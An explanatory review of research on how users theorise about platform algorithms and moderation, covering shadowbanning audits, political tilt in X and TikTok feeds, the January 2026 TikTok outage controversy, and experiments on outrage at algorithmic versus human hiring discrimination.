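Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform whose audience many users regard as mostly female, launched a World Cup channel in June 2026. *Making Sense of Audience Change* (Zhou and Zhou, 2026) analysed 262 comments from eight busy discussions about the men who seemed to be arriving. No interviewer had prompted the commenters, but they were writing for an audience and often in the middle of an argument.

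Many commenters attributed the change to a commercial plan. They wrote that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed growth, or that male users would make its advertising and online shopping more valuable. Some resented this, and one asked the company not to replace all of its existing users by the time it went public. Others approved. "Making money is nothing shameful", wrote one, and another called the strategy "actually quite good". Across the 173 comments that gave a cause for the change, Zhou and Zhou found no significant relationship between that cause and whether the commenter liked the change, which suggests that people can attribute a motive without meaning it as an accusation.

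The cause did go with what people proposed to do. Seventy comments included both a cause and a response:

| Cause given | Use or rely on the feed's filtering | Block, report, confront or exclude people | Explain norms or accommodate newcomers | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm (41 comments) | 38 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Male users or the community (23) | 2 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| The platform or its commercial aims (6) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

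The relationship is strong, with a Cramér's V of 0.583 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Some of it may come from how the comments were coded, because a comment saying that the feed keeps different crowds apart could count as both an algorithmic explanation and reliance on filtering. The data also don't show whether the explanation or the reliance on filtering came first. Someone who has a "not interested" button might settle on an explanation that describes a problem the button can fix.

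The World Cup investment and the platform's growth came up in 82 of the 262 comments, yet only six comments that blamed the platform or its commercial aims included any response (last row), and those six had no common approach. Xiaohongshu lets users reject a football video but gives them no comparable way to object to a growth strategy. The sample is small, but it suggests that a user who correctly identified a commercial motive might be able to do nothing about it except complain.

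Users can also infer a motive when a control fails. One commenter had clicked "not interested" at least fifty times, still saw World Cup posts, and took this as a sign of the company's anxiety. Another had noticed that the feed needed several posts to detect an interest in anime but only one search to detect an interest in arguments about gender. That commenter called the recommendation logic "a little aggressive" but did not suggest a motive, although this observation would have supported one at least as well as the first commenter's did.

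### Removed posts and the "spirit" of a platform

Researchers studying moderation usually start with people whose posts or accounts have been removed. For *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit* (2023), Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues interviewed 24 people from racial, ethnic, gender or sexual minorities. In the previous year, a platform had removed a post or an account belonging to each of them for reasons they disagreed with.

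Their theories typically addressed two problems. One was that platforms removed posts that broke no rule, which a user could blame on bad software. The other was that the rules themselves were biased against people like them, which is closer to a claim about motive, since people wrote the rules. Mayworm and colleagues also mention earlier research in which users suspected that other users had reported their posts. That theory also attributes a motive, but to a personal enemy or political opponent using the platform rather than to the platform itself.

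The researchers use DeVito's idea of platform spirit to explain how users arrive at such theories. Platform spirit is a user's sense of what a platform is for and what it should do. Users form it over time from the company's public statements, its conduct, the features it offers and the values it seems to show, all of which they judge by what they want from the platform.

Suppose a platform removes a trans user's post about healthcare. If she believes the company when it says everyone is welcome, she may assume that a classifier made a mistake. She will see the removal as the company's real opinion of her if she thinks the welcome was only marketing. In the Path Model of Blame, her sense of the platform's spirit would be a preset value, which lets her skip the question of whether anyone intended the removal.

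Earlier work had described how folk theories shape a user's sense of a platform's spirit. Mayworm and colleagues found that each shapes the other. A removal that seemed connected to a participant's identity typically soured their view of the platform. This view shaped their theory of why the removal had happened, and the theory then confirmed the view. This loop could lead someone to mistake a string of errors for hostility. A sensible person would also learn about a platform that really was biased in this way, because each unfair removal should make the next look less like an accident.

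Participants responded by changing their vocabulary to get past the software, posting less or leaving. These theories can also reduce the feedback an operator gets from its users. In earlier research by DeVito, transfeminine TikTok users avoided reporting transphobic posts because they thought the reporting tools couldn't recognise transphobic abuse. Although this belief was about how the tools worked and attributed no motive, it still deprived the platform of the reports it would have needed to find the fault.

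### How users investigate a shadowban

Users can see that a post has been removed, but they can't be sure whether a shadowban has happened. In *The shadow banning controversy*, Savolainen (2022) studied online discussions of shadowbanning as "algorithmic folklore", meaning beliefs and stories about moderation that users pass on informally and that may conflict with the official account. She calls shadowbanning a "potentially non-existing" form of moderation and treats talk about it as evidence of how people experience being governed by algorithms. Her approach can identify users' suspicions and stories without first establishing which are true. It can't show how common these beliefs are, because the people who join such discussions are likely to have a grievance.

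Users also run tests. Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed and interviewed people of different races, genders and sexual orientations about what had happened to their posts. Participants tested one another's suspicions and reported back, which the researchers call collaborative algorithm investigation. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Shadowbanning* (2024) summarises the results.

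Such tests are better suited to finding a restriction than to explaining it. Suppose ten friends all search for a hashtag, and each can find the other nine's posts but nobody can find the photograph that reached eleven people. They would have a decent reason to think something is restricting it, but they wouldn't know whether a classifier had misread the picture or somebody at the company disliked its author's politics. They would have to infer the motive from something else, and their sense of the platform's spirit is an obvious source.

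Instagram, X, TikTok and Facebook have all distanced themselves from shadowbanning or claimed that it doesn't happen on their platforms. The head of Instagram said it was "not a thing", a phrase Cotter (2023) echoes in the title *Shadowbanning is not a thing*. Cotter coined the term "black box gaslighting" for the way platforms can use their apparent authority on their own algorithms to make users doubt what they know about those algorithms. Platforms such as Instagram have tended to blame "technical glitches" when accounts temporarily disappear, according to *Making sense of glitches*.

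A company's denial is weak evidence to a user who already suspects a motive, because a company that was hiding her posts on purpose would presumably deny it too. A less suspicious user may believe the denial. *Dialing it Back* (Kojah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a platform restricts posts without saying so, users are left to think that their posts weren't engaging enough. A creator who accepts this blames herself for someone else's decision. The same silence can therefore lead one user to over-attribute intent and another to under-attribute it.

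Both errors are expensive for people who earn a living from their posts. Kojah and colleagues studied eight creators, including pole dancers and LGBTQIA+ people, through diaries and interviews. The creators did a lot of unpaid work, alone and with others, to avoid restrictions, but this never made their incomes secure.

### Whether moderation invites different motives

People in the feed studies mostly name commercial motives (advertising, attention and growth), while people in the moderation studies talk more about bias against a group. Public accusations also tend to be political. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* lists Republican politicians, Black Lives Matter activists and sex workers among those who have accused platforms of shadowbanning them. These groups would probably disagree about which side the companies are on, but each believes a platform has singled it out.

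A plausible reason for the difference is that a commercial motive explains things that happen to everybody, such as a feed full of advertisements, better than it explains why one user's post disappeared and her friend's didn't. To explain that, she needs a reason specific to her, and she may think first of her politics, identity or enemies.

The evidence for this pattern is weak, though, because the two sets of studies differ in much more than their subject. Mayworm and colleagues recruited only people from marginalised groups who disagreed with a removal, and asked them whether the removal might be related to their identity. In *Platform governance at the margins*, Duffy and Meisner interviewed 30 creators, choosing people with marginalised identities or stigmatised subjects because of persistent reports that algorithms were biased. The Spotify researchers, by contrast, looked for heavy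 users, most of whom turned out to be satisfied. Recruiting participants this way would produce accounts of prejudice in moderation and business motives in recommendations even if the type of system made no difference.

Some evidence doesn't fit this pattern. Mayworm and colleagues cite research on marginalised TikTok users who believed that the platform suppressed content about their identities, and who changed how they used the feed to resist this. People do suspect feeds of prejudice when they have reason to worry about it. On Xiaohongshu, many people arguing about men and women, a highly political subject, still attributed the platform's behaviour to money.

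The boundary between feeds and moderation systems is also blurred. A shadowban is a moderation decision that takes effect through ranking or search, so a user whose photograph gets eleven views can't tell whether ranking or moderation is responsible. She will probably ask what was wrong with the photograph if she assumes it was ranking, and who objected to it if she assumes it was moderation. She may come to suspect a political motive because of this assumption, which she barely noticed making.

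Other motives fit neither category. Kojah and colleagues link much of the suppression of nudity and sexual expression to a 2018 American law that made platforms liable for facilitating sex trafficking and sex work, which gave companies a reason to remove too much. A dancer who loses her audience because of this caution might reasonably feel that the company despises her body, even though the policy came from its lawyers' fear of being sued. She would still be right that people had chosen a policy that hurt her.

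There may also be no single mind behind the result. Savolainen (2023) argues in the Finnish summary of her dissertation, *Who is the algorithm?*, that no one person or party controls all the rules in such a system, or necessarily even knows them, because the system keeps learning from users who are themselves reacting to it. Folk theories rarely include this possibility, perhaps because it leaves angry users with no one to complain to.

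A fairer test would show one pool of people the same drop in views, tell half that ranking caused it and half that moderation did, and ask everyone why they thought it happened. Until someone does this, the idea that users see feeds as commercial and moderation as political is a reasonable hypothesis that the interviews suggest but can't confirm.

### How common these beliefs are

Small interview studies can reveal what users believe, but they give only a rough idea of how common each belief is. If 5% of users hold a particular theory, the chance that at least one of 40 randomly chosen users holds it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, so 40 interviews will usually turn up even a fairly rare belief if people mention it. But if 20 of the 40 held a theory, the true share among all users could easily be from about 35% to 65%. Both calculations are optimistic because they assume a random sample, while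 these researchers recruited through flyers, mailing lists, Reddit and their own social media accounts.

Few of these studies aimed to count how many users hold each theory. DeVito and colleagues and Milton and colleagues both kept recruiting until they reached theoretical saturation, the point at which further participants add little that is new. This is a sensible way to collect the full range of theories, but it doesn't show whether half of all users hold a given theory or only a handful.

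Larger studies tend to measure something slightly different from belief in a motive. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected the metaphors people use for Facebook's feed and for Twitter, with samples of 3,375, 1,547 and 1,597. They then grouped the metaphors into folk theories using factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to go together. A metaphor can reveal an attitude, but someone who compares a feed to a spy doesn't necessarily believe that anyone is spying.

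Ungless, Markl and Ross (2025), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, surveyed 627 TikTok users in the United Kingdom and found that marginalised users often feel censored for posts that break no rules. Some of them no doubt think TikTok does this on purpose, but others might blame a bad classifier, so the finding doesn't show how many believe the suppression is deliberate.

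To measure how many users believe a platform censors people, a survey would have to ask separately about four beliefs that are often combined in everyday talk about censorship: that the platform sometimes limits how many people see a post, that it limits some kinds of post more than others, that the people who run it meant to hold back a particular group or opinion, and that someone there has made a decision about the user personally. A user might hold only the first two, but if she answered yes to a single question about whether the platform "censors" people, she would be counted as holding all four.

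Even a perfect survey would show only what people believe. Few of these researchers could have checked their participants' theories against the software, and most didn't try. When interviewees asked DeVito and colleagues whether their theories were right, the interviewers said they didn't know.

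## How often users' suspicions turn out to be right

The woman whose photograph reached eleven people suspects that something cut her audience, that it singled out her or people like her, and that somebody intended this. She could be right about the effect, the target or the motive and wrong about the others. Nobody knows how often users are right about all three, because finding out would require a random sample of suspicions and the platform's records for each. But researchers and journalists have checked enough cases to show where suspicions tend to go wrong.

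### What counts as a check

*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a representative American survey on how people concluded that a platform had shadowbanned them. The most common method was noticing a drop in engagement (44%), followed by checking from a second account (42%). Checking from a second account is more useful because it can show that a post is missing from a search, whereas a drop in likes may only mean that people didn't care for the post.

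Stronger evidence comes in four main forms:

| Check | What it can show | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An outside audit of many accounts or posts | Whether one group reaches fewer people than another | The reason, and any effect too small to detect |
| Leaked or published rules | What the operator told its staff or software to restrict | How often anyone applied the rule |
| The operator's admission | That a restriction happened | Whether the stated reason is the whole reason |
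| A test that includes harmless content | Whether a fault affects everything or a filter affects one subject | Who ordered the filter, if there is one |

An operator's denial is much weaker evidence. Representatives of ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, swore to Congress that the company would not and could not use the app to track particular people. According to Lawfare, leaks and further reporting then revealed that ByteDance staff had used a journalist's TikTok account to follow her movements. The company apologised and fired a few employees.

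### One in 40 Twitter accounts

The best-known estimate of how common shadowbans are comes from *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2020), which tested more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles in April 2020 for three restrictions. The mildest kept Twitter from suggesting an account when someone began to type its name. The next kept the account out of search results, even for its exact name. The harshest showed other users "This tweet is unavailable" in place of the account's posts. The researchers counted an account as shadowbanned if it had any of the three.

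The figure of nearly one in 40 (2.34%) covers only the randomly chosen accounts in the crawl and the people they interacted with. The rate was 0.50% among French members of parliament and their contacts. Combining the counts for all four groups, which also included celebrities and suspected bots, gives about 1.5%. The random accounts all dated from before late 2015, so 2.34% isn't quite the rate for Twitter as a whole.

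The tests should produce almost no false alarms, since a person can confirm each result by looking. But they would miss a user whose posts Twitter had only ranked lower, and the woman with eleven views suspects her own platform of doing this to her.

Twitter had blamed such restrictions on bugs. But the restricted accounts came in clusters, whereas a bug that affected users at random would have scattered them evenly. In one network of 703 accounts, Twitter had restricted 45%. Users with a restricted contact were nearly four times as likely as others to be restricted themselves.

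This rules out a bug that affects everyone with equal probability, but a selective bug, such as a spam classifier that misread one community's slang, would also produce clusters. According to *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*, Twitter said in 2018 that it judged accounts partly by who followed them and how others interacted with them. Such a rule would also produce clusters, because a whole community could lose visibility without anyone at Twitter having chosen that outcome.

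The same article reports a survey in which one in 25 American Twitter users believed the site had shadowbanned them. That is close to the French rate, but the survey didn't test anyone's account, so the believers and the restricted users may be mostly different people. If belief were unrelated to actual restrictions, only about one believer in 40 would be right. Another study, which Ibrahim and Girmay summarise, repeatedly tested about 25,000 American accounts and found that shadowbans were rare and concentrated among accounts that behaved like bots. An ordinary person's chances of having one may therefore be even lower.

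### What a sudden fall in views proves

A sharp fall in views over one week can be weak evidence that a platform has restricted a user. Suppose a platform restricts one user in 40, and 90% of restricted users see such a fall. Suppose 20% of unrestricted users also see one, because of chance or a dull post. Out of 4,000 users, 100 are restricted, and 90 of those see a fall. Of the other 3,900, 780 see a fall. Only 90 of the 870 users with a fall, about 10%, are restricted.

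The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before the evidence by how much likelier the evidence is if the suspicion is true:

(1/39) × (0.9/0.2) ≈ 0.115, or a probability of about 10%

The fall makes a restriction four times as likely as before, but nine out of ten users who treat the fall as proof are still wrong. That proportion depends heavily on how many users the platform restricts. If it restricted one user in ten, a fall would imply a 33% chance of a restriction. The French figure is only a rough guide to the actual rate, since it covers different restrictions on one site in 2020.

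A pattern across many accounts can be much stronger evidence. Suppose ten people who post about the same subject agree in advance to compare their view counts to find out whether the platform is restricting that subject. They again start from a probability of one in 40. With the same invented rates, about two of the ten would see a fall even without a restriction. If k of them see a fall, the odds of a restriction become (1/39) × (0.9/0.2)ᵏ × (0.1/0.8)¹⁰⁻ᵏ.

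| Accounts with a sharp fall, out of ten | Probability that the platform is restricting the subject |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 5% |
| 7 | 65% |
| 8 | 99% |

The probability rises this steeply only if the ten people joined before they knew their results. If they found each other by complaining about low views, all ten would report a fall whatever the platform was doing.

The falls in users' views must also be independent of each other when there is no restriction. Suppose a data centre loses power and 90% of all users see their views collapse. A fall is then just as likely without a restriction as with one, so even if all ten users see a fall, the probability of a restriction stays at one in 40. The ten users could check for this by comparing their views with those of ten users who post about cooking. If both groups' views had collapsed, the first group would have no reason to suspect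 a restriction on their own subject.

### Suspicions that proved right

Leaked rules have confirmed some suspicions that might have sounded paranoid. In 2020, The Intercept published internal TikTok documents that told moderators to keep certain videos out of the main feed. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem* quotes some of the reasons, including "ugly facial looks", "too many wrinkles" and backgrounds showing slums. A user could have been right to suspect that TikTok was hiding her videos because of her face. TikTok used the rules until at least late 2019 and says it has since retired them.

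Users have also used their own records to support their suspicions. Carolina Are, a social media researcher who teaches pole dancing, documented in a journal article how Instagram hid pole-dancing posts from its Explore pages and from the "Recent" tab of hashtags. Her evidence supports the claim that Instagram restricted this kind of content, but it doesn't establish whether the company objected to the dancers or was being cautious for legal reasons.

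In other cases, users noticed a real effect but may have been wrong about whom it targeted. In 2018, Twitter's search bar briefly stopped suggesting the names of several prominent Republicans, including the congressmen Jim Jordan, Mark Meadows and Matt Gaetz. After Vice reported this, many conservatives took it as proof of bias. Twitter said a bug had affected hundreds of thousands of users across the political spectrum. If so, Twitter had made the Republicans harder to find but had not singled them out. But only Twitter had the records to confirm this, so people who already distrusted the company had little reason to change their minds.

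### Unequal results from a neutral rule

A restriction that falls much more heavily on one political side isn't necessarily politically biased. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 American election. Trump supporters were 4.4 times as likely as Biden supporters to be suspended, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* (2024), but they had also shared far more links to untrustworthy sites.

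In a hypothetical case, a platform suspends anyone who shares ten links from a list of fraudulent sites, using software that has no information about users' politics. If 8% of one party's supporters share that many links and 2% of the other's do, the first party's supporters will be suspended at four times the rate of the second's. They will correctly observe that their side loses more accounts than their opponents do.

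The result may depend on who decides which sites are untrustworthy, because if the raters lean left, the list itself may be biased. Mosleh and colleagues therefore also used ratings from politically balanced groups and from groups made up only of Republicans, and the difference in sharing remained. They found similar patterns in data covering 16 countries from 2016 to 2023. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) instead relied on Community Notes, X's system for letting users add corrections to posts, which requires agreement among the users who rate each note.

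These results show that a neutral rule could have produced unequal suspensions, but not that Twitter's enforcement was neutral. A biased company could also have suspended more of the people who shared more misinformation. Even under a neutral rule, the result would still involve human choice, because staff decided which behaviour to punish and could see from the figures which side was losing more accounts.

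### Political tilt in feeds

Several audits have found that feeds favour one side. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, an experiment in the summer of 2023 with 4,965 American users of X. The researchers paid each participant to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts for about seven weeks. Some participants also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see under each setting.

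| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |

Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, so a conservative scrolling through either could easily have concluded that X favoured liberals. Only a comparison of the two feeds shows that the algorithm raised the share of conservative posts more than the share of liberal ones. Moving from the chronological to the algorithmic feed also made people somewhat more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations, but didn't change their party loyalties.

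The role of X's owner, Elon Musk, in this tilt is less certain than many people would assume. The experiment took place about a year before he endorsed Donald Trump, and Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016, long before Musk bought the company, already gave priority to right-wing content. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological one, so the tilt might be a by-product of selecting for popularity. We can't tell from the experiment whether it was, or whether anyone at X knew about the tilt and was happy to keep it.

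Audits using sock puppets, which are automated accounts that imitate real users, have produced similar results. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes one that found a small but consistent skew towards right-leaning authors on Twitter. Another audit used 120 sock puppets on X during the 2024 presidential election and found that right-leaning accounts benefited most when the feed showed posts from accounts the user didn't follow.

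TikTok's feed also leaned right in that election. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments with sock puppet accounts. Their essay *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* describes the method. Each week the researchers set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. An account first watched up to 400 videos from one party's channels, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Videos attacking the viewer's own party made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw but only 5.8% of what Republican accounts saw.

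Popularity didn't explain this skew. The researchers built 48 statistical models to predict it from likes, comments, shares and follower counts, and the actual skew was substantially larger than every prediction. There could still be an innocent explanation, such as TikTok treating independent creators differently from officeholders. The Republican channels used to train the accounts belonged more often to independent creators, and the Democratic ones more often to officeholders. The researchers say they can't tell whether the skew was deliberate, emerged from the system's response to what people were posting, or both.

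Users can also infer little about any one account from a tilt across a whole feed. Ibrahim and Girmay describe a 2022 study that compared Twitter users with a randomly chosen group who had no algorithmic feed. The algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries, but the study found no significant link between an individual politician's party and how much the algorithm amplified them. A left-wing user could therefore be correct that a feed favours right-leaning content but wrong about why few people saw her own post.

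### TikTok in January 2026

On 22 January 2026, a joint venture owned mostly by American investors took control of TikTok's US business, under a law intended to separate the app from its Chinese parent, ByteDance. ByteDance kept a minority stake and ownership of the algorithm. One of the lead investors was Oracle, run by Larry Ellison, a close ally of President Trump. As a law professor points out in Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026), the law had in effect let the president choose the new owners. Users therefore had grounds for distrust before anything went wrong.

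Within days, users couldn't upload videos about immigration raids or about Alex Pretti, a protester shot dead in Minneapolis, or found that their videos showed zero views. Some also couldn't send the word "Epstein" in a private message. According to NPR's *TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages* (2026), they saw a prompt saying that the message might break TikTok's rules and that the app had blocked it "to protect our community". Trump's past connection with Jeffrey Epstein, the late sex offender, had troubled his administration for months.

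Many creators took this as confirmation that the new owners were working for Trump. California state senator Scott Wiener said, "TikTok is now state-controlled media" (quoted in Reason, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom announced a review, and his office said it had "independently confirmed instances" of suppressed content critical of Trump (The Star, *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism*, 2026).

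The joint venture blamed a power failure at an American data centre, which Oracle attributed to the winter storm then crossing the country. Global Dating Insights' *TikTok Addresses US App "Cascading Systems Failure"* (2026) reports the company's explanation that creators' zero views and seemingly missing earnings were display errors. TikTok told NPR that it had no rule against the name "Epstein" and was still investigating why some messages failed.

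Richard Lawler, a reporter at The Verge, then ran a test that can distinguish a general fault from a targeted filter. Daily Dot reports that TikTok was also blocking many harmless one-word messages, including "test", while full sentences containing the same words went through. The Express Tribune (2026) confirms that this included sentences with "Epstein" in them. A filter aimed at the name should have let "test" through and blocked the sentences containing "Epstein".

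Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts* reports that Newsom's office tried to send a message containing "Epstein" and received the warning. This confirmed the effect, but without a harmless message for comparison, the office could not show that TikTok was targeting the word.

The advocacy site People First noted in *When the Platform Becomes the Story* that engagement with videos about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had fallen by about 90% on TikTok while rising on Instagram. The rise on Instagram rules out a loss of interest in the subject, but TikTok could still have been failing for every subject. Eight academics checked this for Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026) by tracking posts that mentioned ICE, Pretti, Trump or Epstein and posts containing "recipe" or "oscar". On 25 January,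 the day of the reported power failure, the number of posts on all these subjects fell almost to zero. Views of both political and non-political videos also fell sharply, then began to recover.

The academics couldn't see private messages, and their method would have missed a restriction on a small number of posts. It could also have missed TikTok hiding some anti-Trump posts while promoting some pro-Trump ones, since both kinds contain his name. TikTok said it hadn't changed its algorithm since the takeover. Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the eight academics, told NPR that the company could say almost anything about this and "we can't verify it".

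Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of California announced investigation into TikTok over alleged censorship* (2026) listed the state's review as under deliberation at the end of January, and California does not seem to have announced a finding since.

### TikTok after the takeover

In April 2026, Ibrahim and Girmay looked for subtler suppression by recording the views of 2,753 videos every hour, from 67 accounts on opposing sides of arguments about immigration enforcement, Trump, and Israel and Palestine. When they treated each hourly reading as a separate piece of evidence, they found a gap in reach between the two sides that would arise by chance less than once in 10¹⁴⁰ times.

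The gap appeared only because the analysis treated hourly readings of the same video as separate evidence. A video's view count at three o'clock is nearly the same as at two o'clock, so a hundred readings of one video contain little more information than one. When the researchers used a single figure for each account, they found no significant difference on any of the three subjects. They also shuffled the political labels at random, so that no real difference could exist. They still found a significant difference 95% of the time using the hourly readings, compared with 4% using one figure per account.

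The result rules out only fairly large effects. For videos about Trump, a pro-Trump account could still have reached more people relative to its following than an anti-Trump account in up to about three-quarters of pairings, compared with half under an even-handed feed. The view counts were worldwide totals, which would dilute the effect of any suppression confined to the United States. Too few accounts posted about immigration enforcement, the subject of many of the January complaints, to draw any conclusion about it.

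The researchers found that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos drew more likes, shares and saves per view than videos taking the opposite side. This may help explain why creators feel suppressed. Someone whose viewers are unusually enthusiastic could reasonably expect the feed to show her videos to more people, and suspect interference when it doesn't.

Some politicians suspected the same algorithm of serving the Chinese government instead. In a letter to the joint venture in May 2026, US senator Edward Markey (2026) asked how it would stop that government from manipulating the feed, and complained that it had disclosed little in four months. One promised safeguard was a review of the source code. The letter cites a Justice Department official's statement that TikTok's software had about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years. Even then, the official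 said, the review couldn't establish that the features would serve harmless commercial ends. A line of code that promotes one kind of video looks the same whether its author wanted profit or influence, so it is hard to identify motive by reading the code.

### Effect, target and motive

When many people notice an effect at once, the effect is usually the part of their suspicion most likely to be right. TikTok's users couldn't send those messages, and Twitter's search bar had stopped suggesting those politicians. A single user's low view count is much weaker evidence of a real effect.

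People are more often wrong about who is being targeted, because they see what happened to them and their friends but rarely what happened to strangers. Outsiders can also check this most easily, sometimes by sending a one-word message. Such checks don't always show that the company did nothing wrong, and the leaked TikTok rules described the target in more insulting terms than many users would have guessed.

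Claims about motive are seldom confirmed, partly because the evidence is inside the company. None of the audits here could have shown a motive even if there had been one. Outsiders who have learned what a company knew or intended have mostly relied on leaks, as with Facebook's weakened filter for harmful posts or ByteDance's tracking of a journalist. Failing to confirm a motive therefore doesn't disprove it, and a user who has shown what a system does and to whom has good reason to demand an explanation.

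She has less reason to announce the motive herself. The academics who studied TikTok's power failure warn of a "Suspect's Dividend", in which a company has less to lose by favouring the government if people will accuse it of doing so whatever it does.

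## How a perceived motive changes blame

Outsiders can rarely confirm why a company did something, but their beliefs about its motive still affect how angry they get and whom they hold responsible. Psychologists have tested this mostly with stories about hiring, because these let them describe the same discrimination to every participant and change only who carried it out. Most of these experiments find an "algorithmic outrage deficit", in which people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does.

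### The hiring experiments

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, named the deficit and tested it in eight studies, which 3,978 people completed. They based the story on a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then scrapped. The tool marked down applications containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon says it never used the tool.

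In the usual version, an audit finds that a technology company called AeonTech hires almost no women as software engineers, although many apply. The cause is the first round of screening, which gives each applicant one to five stars and systematically rates women lower. Half of the participants read that a human resources (HR) specialist assigned the stars, and the other half read that a self-learning algorithm did.

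In the first study, 230 people rated how strongly they agreed that the screener was sexist and prejudiced, disliked women and didn't want to hire them for highly skilled jobs. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement averaged 72 for the specialist and 54 for the algorithm. Participants also thought the algorithm had discriminated less (80 versus 89), even though women got lower ratings than men in both versions.

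The second study asked 770 people how angry, outraged and disgusted they were at the discrimination. Their ratings averaged 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Bigman and colleagues had found no significant difference among the first 240 participants, so they announced that they would recruit more. Adding participants after checking the results makes a false positive more likely, but the final difference was much too clear to be explained that way. Five further studies on race, age and gender found the same pattern. The effect ranged from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations, and the smallest was in a sample of about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population.

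Bigman and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference in outrage perceived prejudice could explain. Participants in the second study rated the algorithm 15.3 points less prejudiced than the specialist, and each additional point of perceived prejudice went with about 0.85 points more outrage. Multiplying the two gives 13 points, enough to account for the whole 12.3-point difference in outrage. People who saw the algorithm and the specialist as equally prejudiced would therefore be about equally outraged by them.

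Prejudice is distinct from intention here. A manager who passes over women because he expects them to leave sooner intends the result but may not dislike women. Participants also attributed less intention to the algorithm, which explained part of the difference in outrage, but perceived prejudice still mattered after the analysis accounted for intention.

### Sexist makers and humanlike software

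A mediation analysis can't show whether people are outraged because they think the screener is prejudiced, or call it prejudiced because they are already outraged. Bigman and colleagues therefore varied the apparent motive directly, in a study with 783 Americans and Canadians. Some read that Amazon had let a Mr. Davie make its hiring decisions and that he had discriminated against women. Others read the same about a program called CompNet. Some of the CompNet readers were also told that its developer was a company run by men, with a reputation for being hostile to women and paying them less. Another group of them was told that the developer was a company run by women that employed and paid both sexes equally.

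| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice (1–7) | Outrage (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. Davie | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| CompNet, from the company hostile to women | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| CompNet, makers not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| CompNet, from the company run by women | 3.79 | 4.96 |

When the software's makers were sexist, participants' outrage rose to the same level as for Mr. Davie. So people can be just as outraged by what software does if they see a human motive behind it. The result could partly be a halo effect, in which participants disliked the developer and so judged everything connected with it more harshly.

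The result in the bottom row of the table could be useful to an operator. Bigman and colleagues suggest that companies can reduce public outrage by having a diverse team write their algorithms. Participants had some reason to be less suspicious of the company run by women, since it was less likely to have built ill will into its program. But the women CompNet rejected were no better off, and an operator could also reduce outrage somewhat by advertising its programmers' values without checking what the program does.

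Making the software itself seem to have a motive didn't have the same effect. In another study, 737 people read about AeonTech's algorithm, which was either compared to a human on a hiring committee, with its own tastes and opinions, or described as a tool that computes information. Those who read the humanlike description saw more prejudice in the algorithm (60 versus 46), but outrage was 52 in both groups. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people are also more forgiving of humanlike machines, and that this offset the effect of the perceived prejudice. Their explanation fits the data, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Perhaps a motive also angers people more when it belongs to someone who could have known better.

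### Whether the company gets off more lightly

Bigman and colleagues measured outrage at a company responsible for discrimination, as distinct from outrage at the discriminatory act, by questioning 458 people before and after they learned about the discrimination. At first, participants were angrier at AeonTech for screening applicants with an algorithm (24 out of 100) than with an HR specialist (11). After they learned what had happened, the scores were 65 and 60, a difference that could easily be chance. Outrage rose less when AeonTech used the algorithm, by 41 points instead of 49, but it still ended up no lower.

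Using an algorithm did protect the company slightly when 211 people compared two companies side by side. They gave the company with the biased algorithm 54 points for blame, punishment and anger, and the one with the biased specialist 60. Other participants compared two companies that hired unusually many women, and gave less credit to the one whose algorithm was responsible (42 against 51). That makes sense if people praise good motives as well as condemn bad ones.

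The effect on legal blame was larger. In the last of the eight studies, 225 men read that rejected applicants were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination. Their agreement that the company was liable averaged 67 when the specialist had rated the women and 49 when the algorithm had. But the researchers had told them that this kind of lawsuit requires proof of discriminatory intent, so anyone who doubted that an algorithm could have such intent was applying the rule as stated. American law also allows claims against hiring practices that have an unjustified unequal effect, whatever the motive, but the study didn't cover those.

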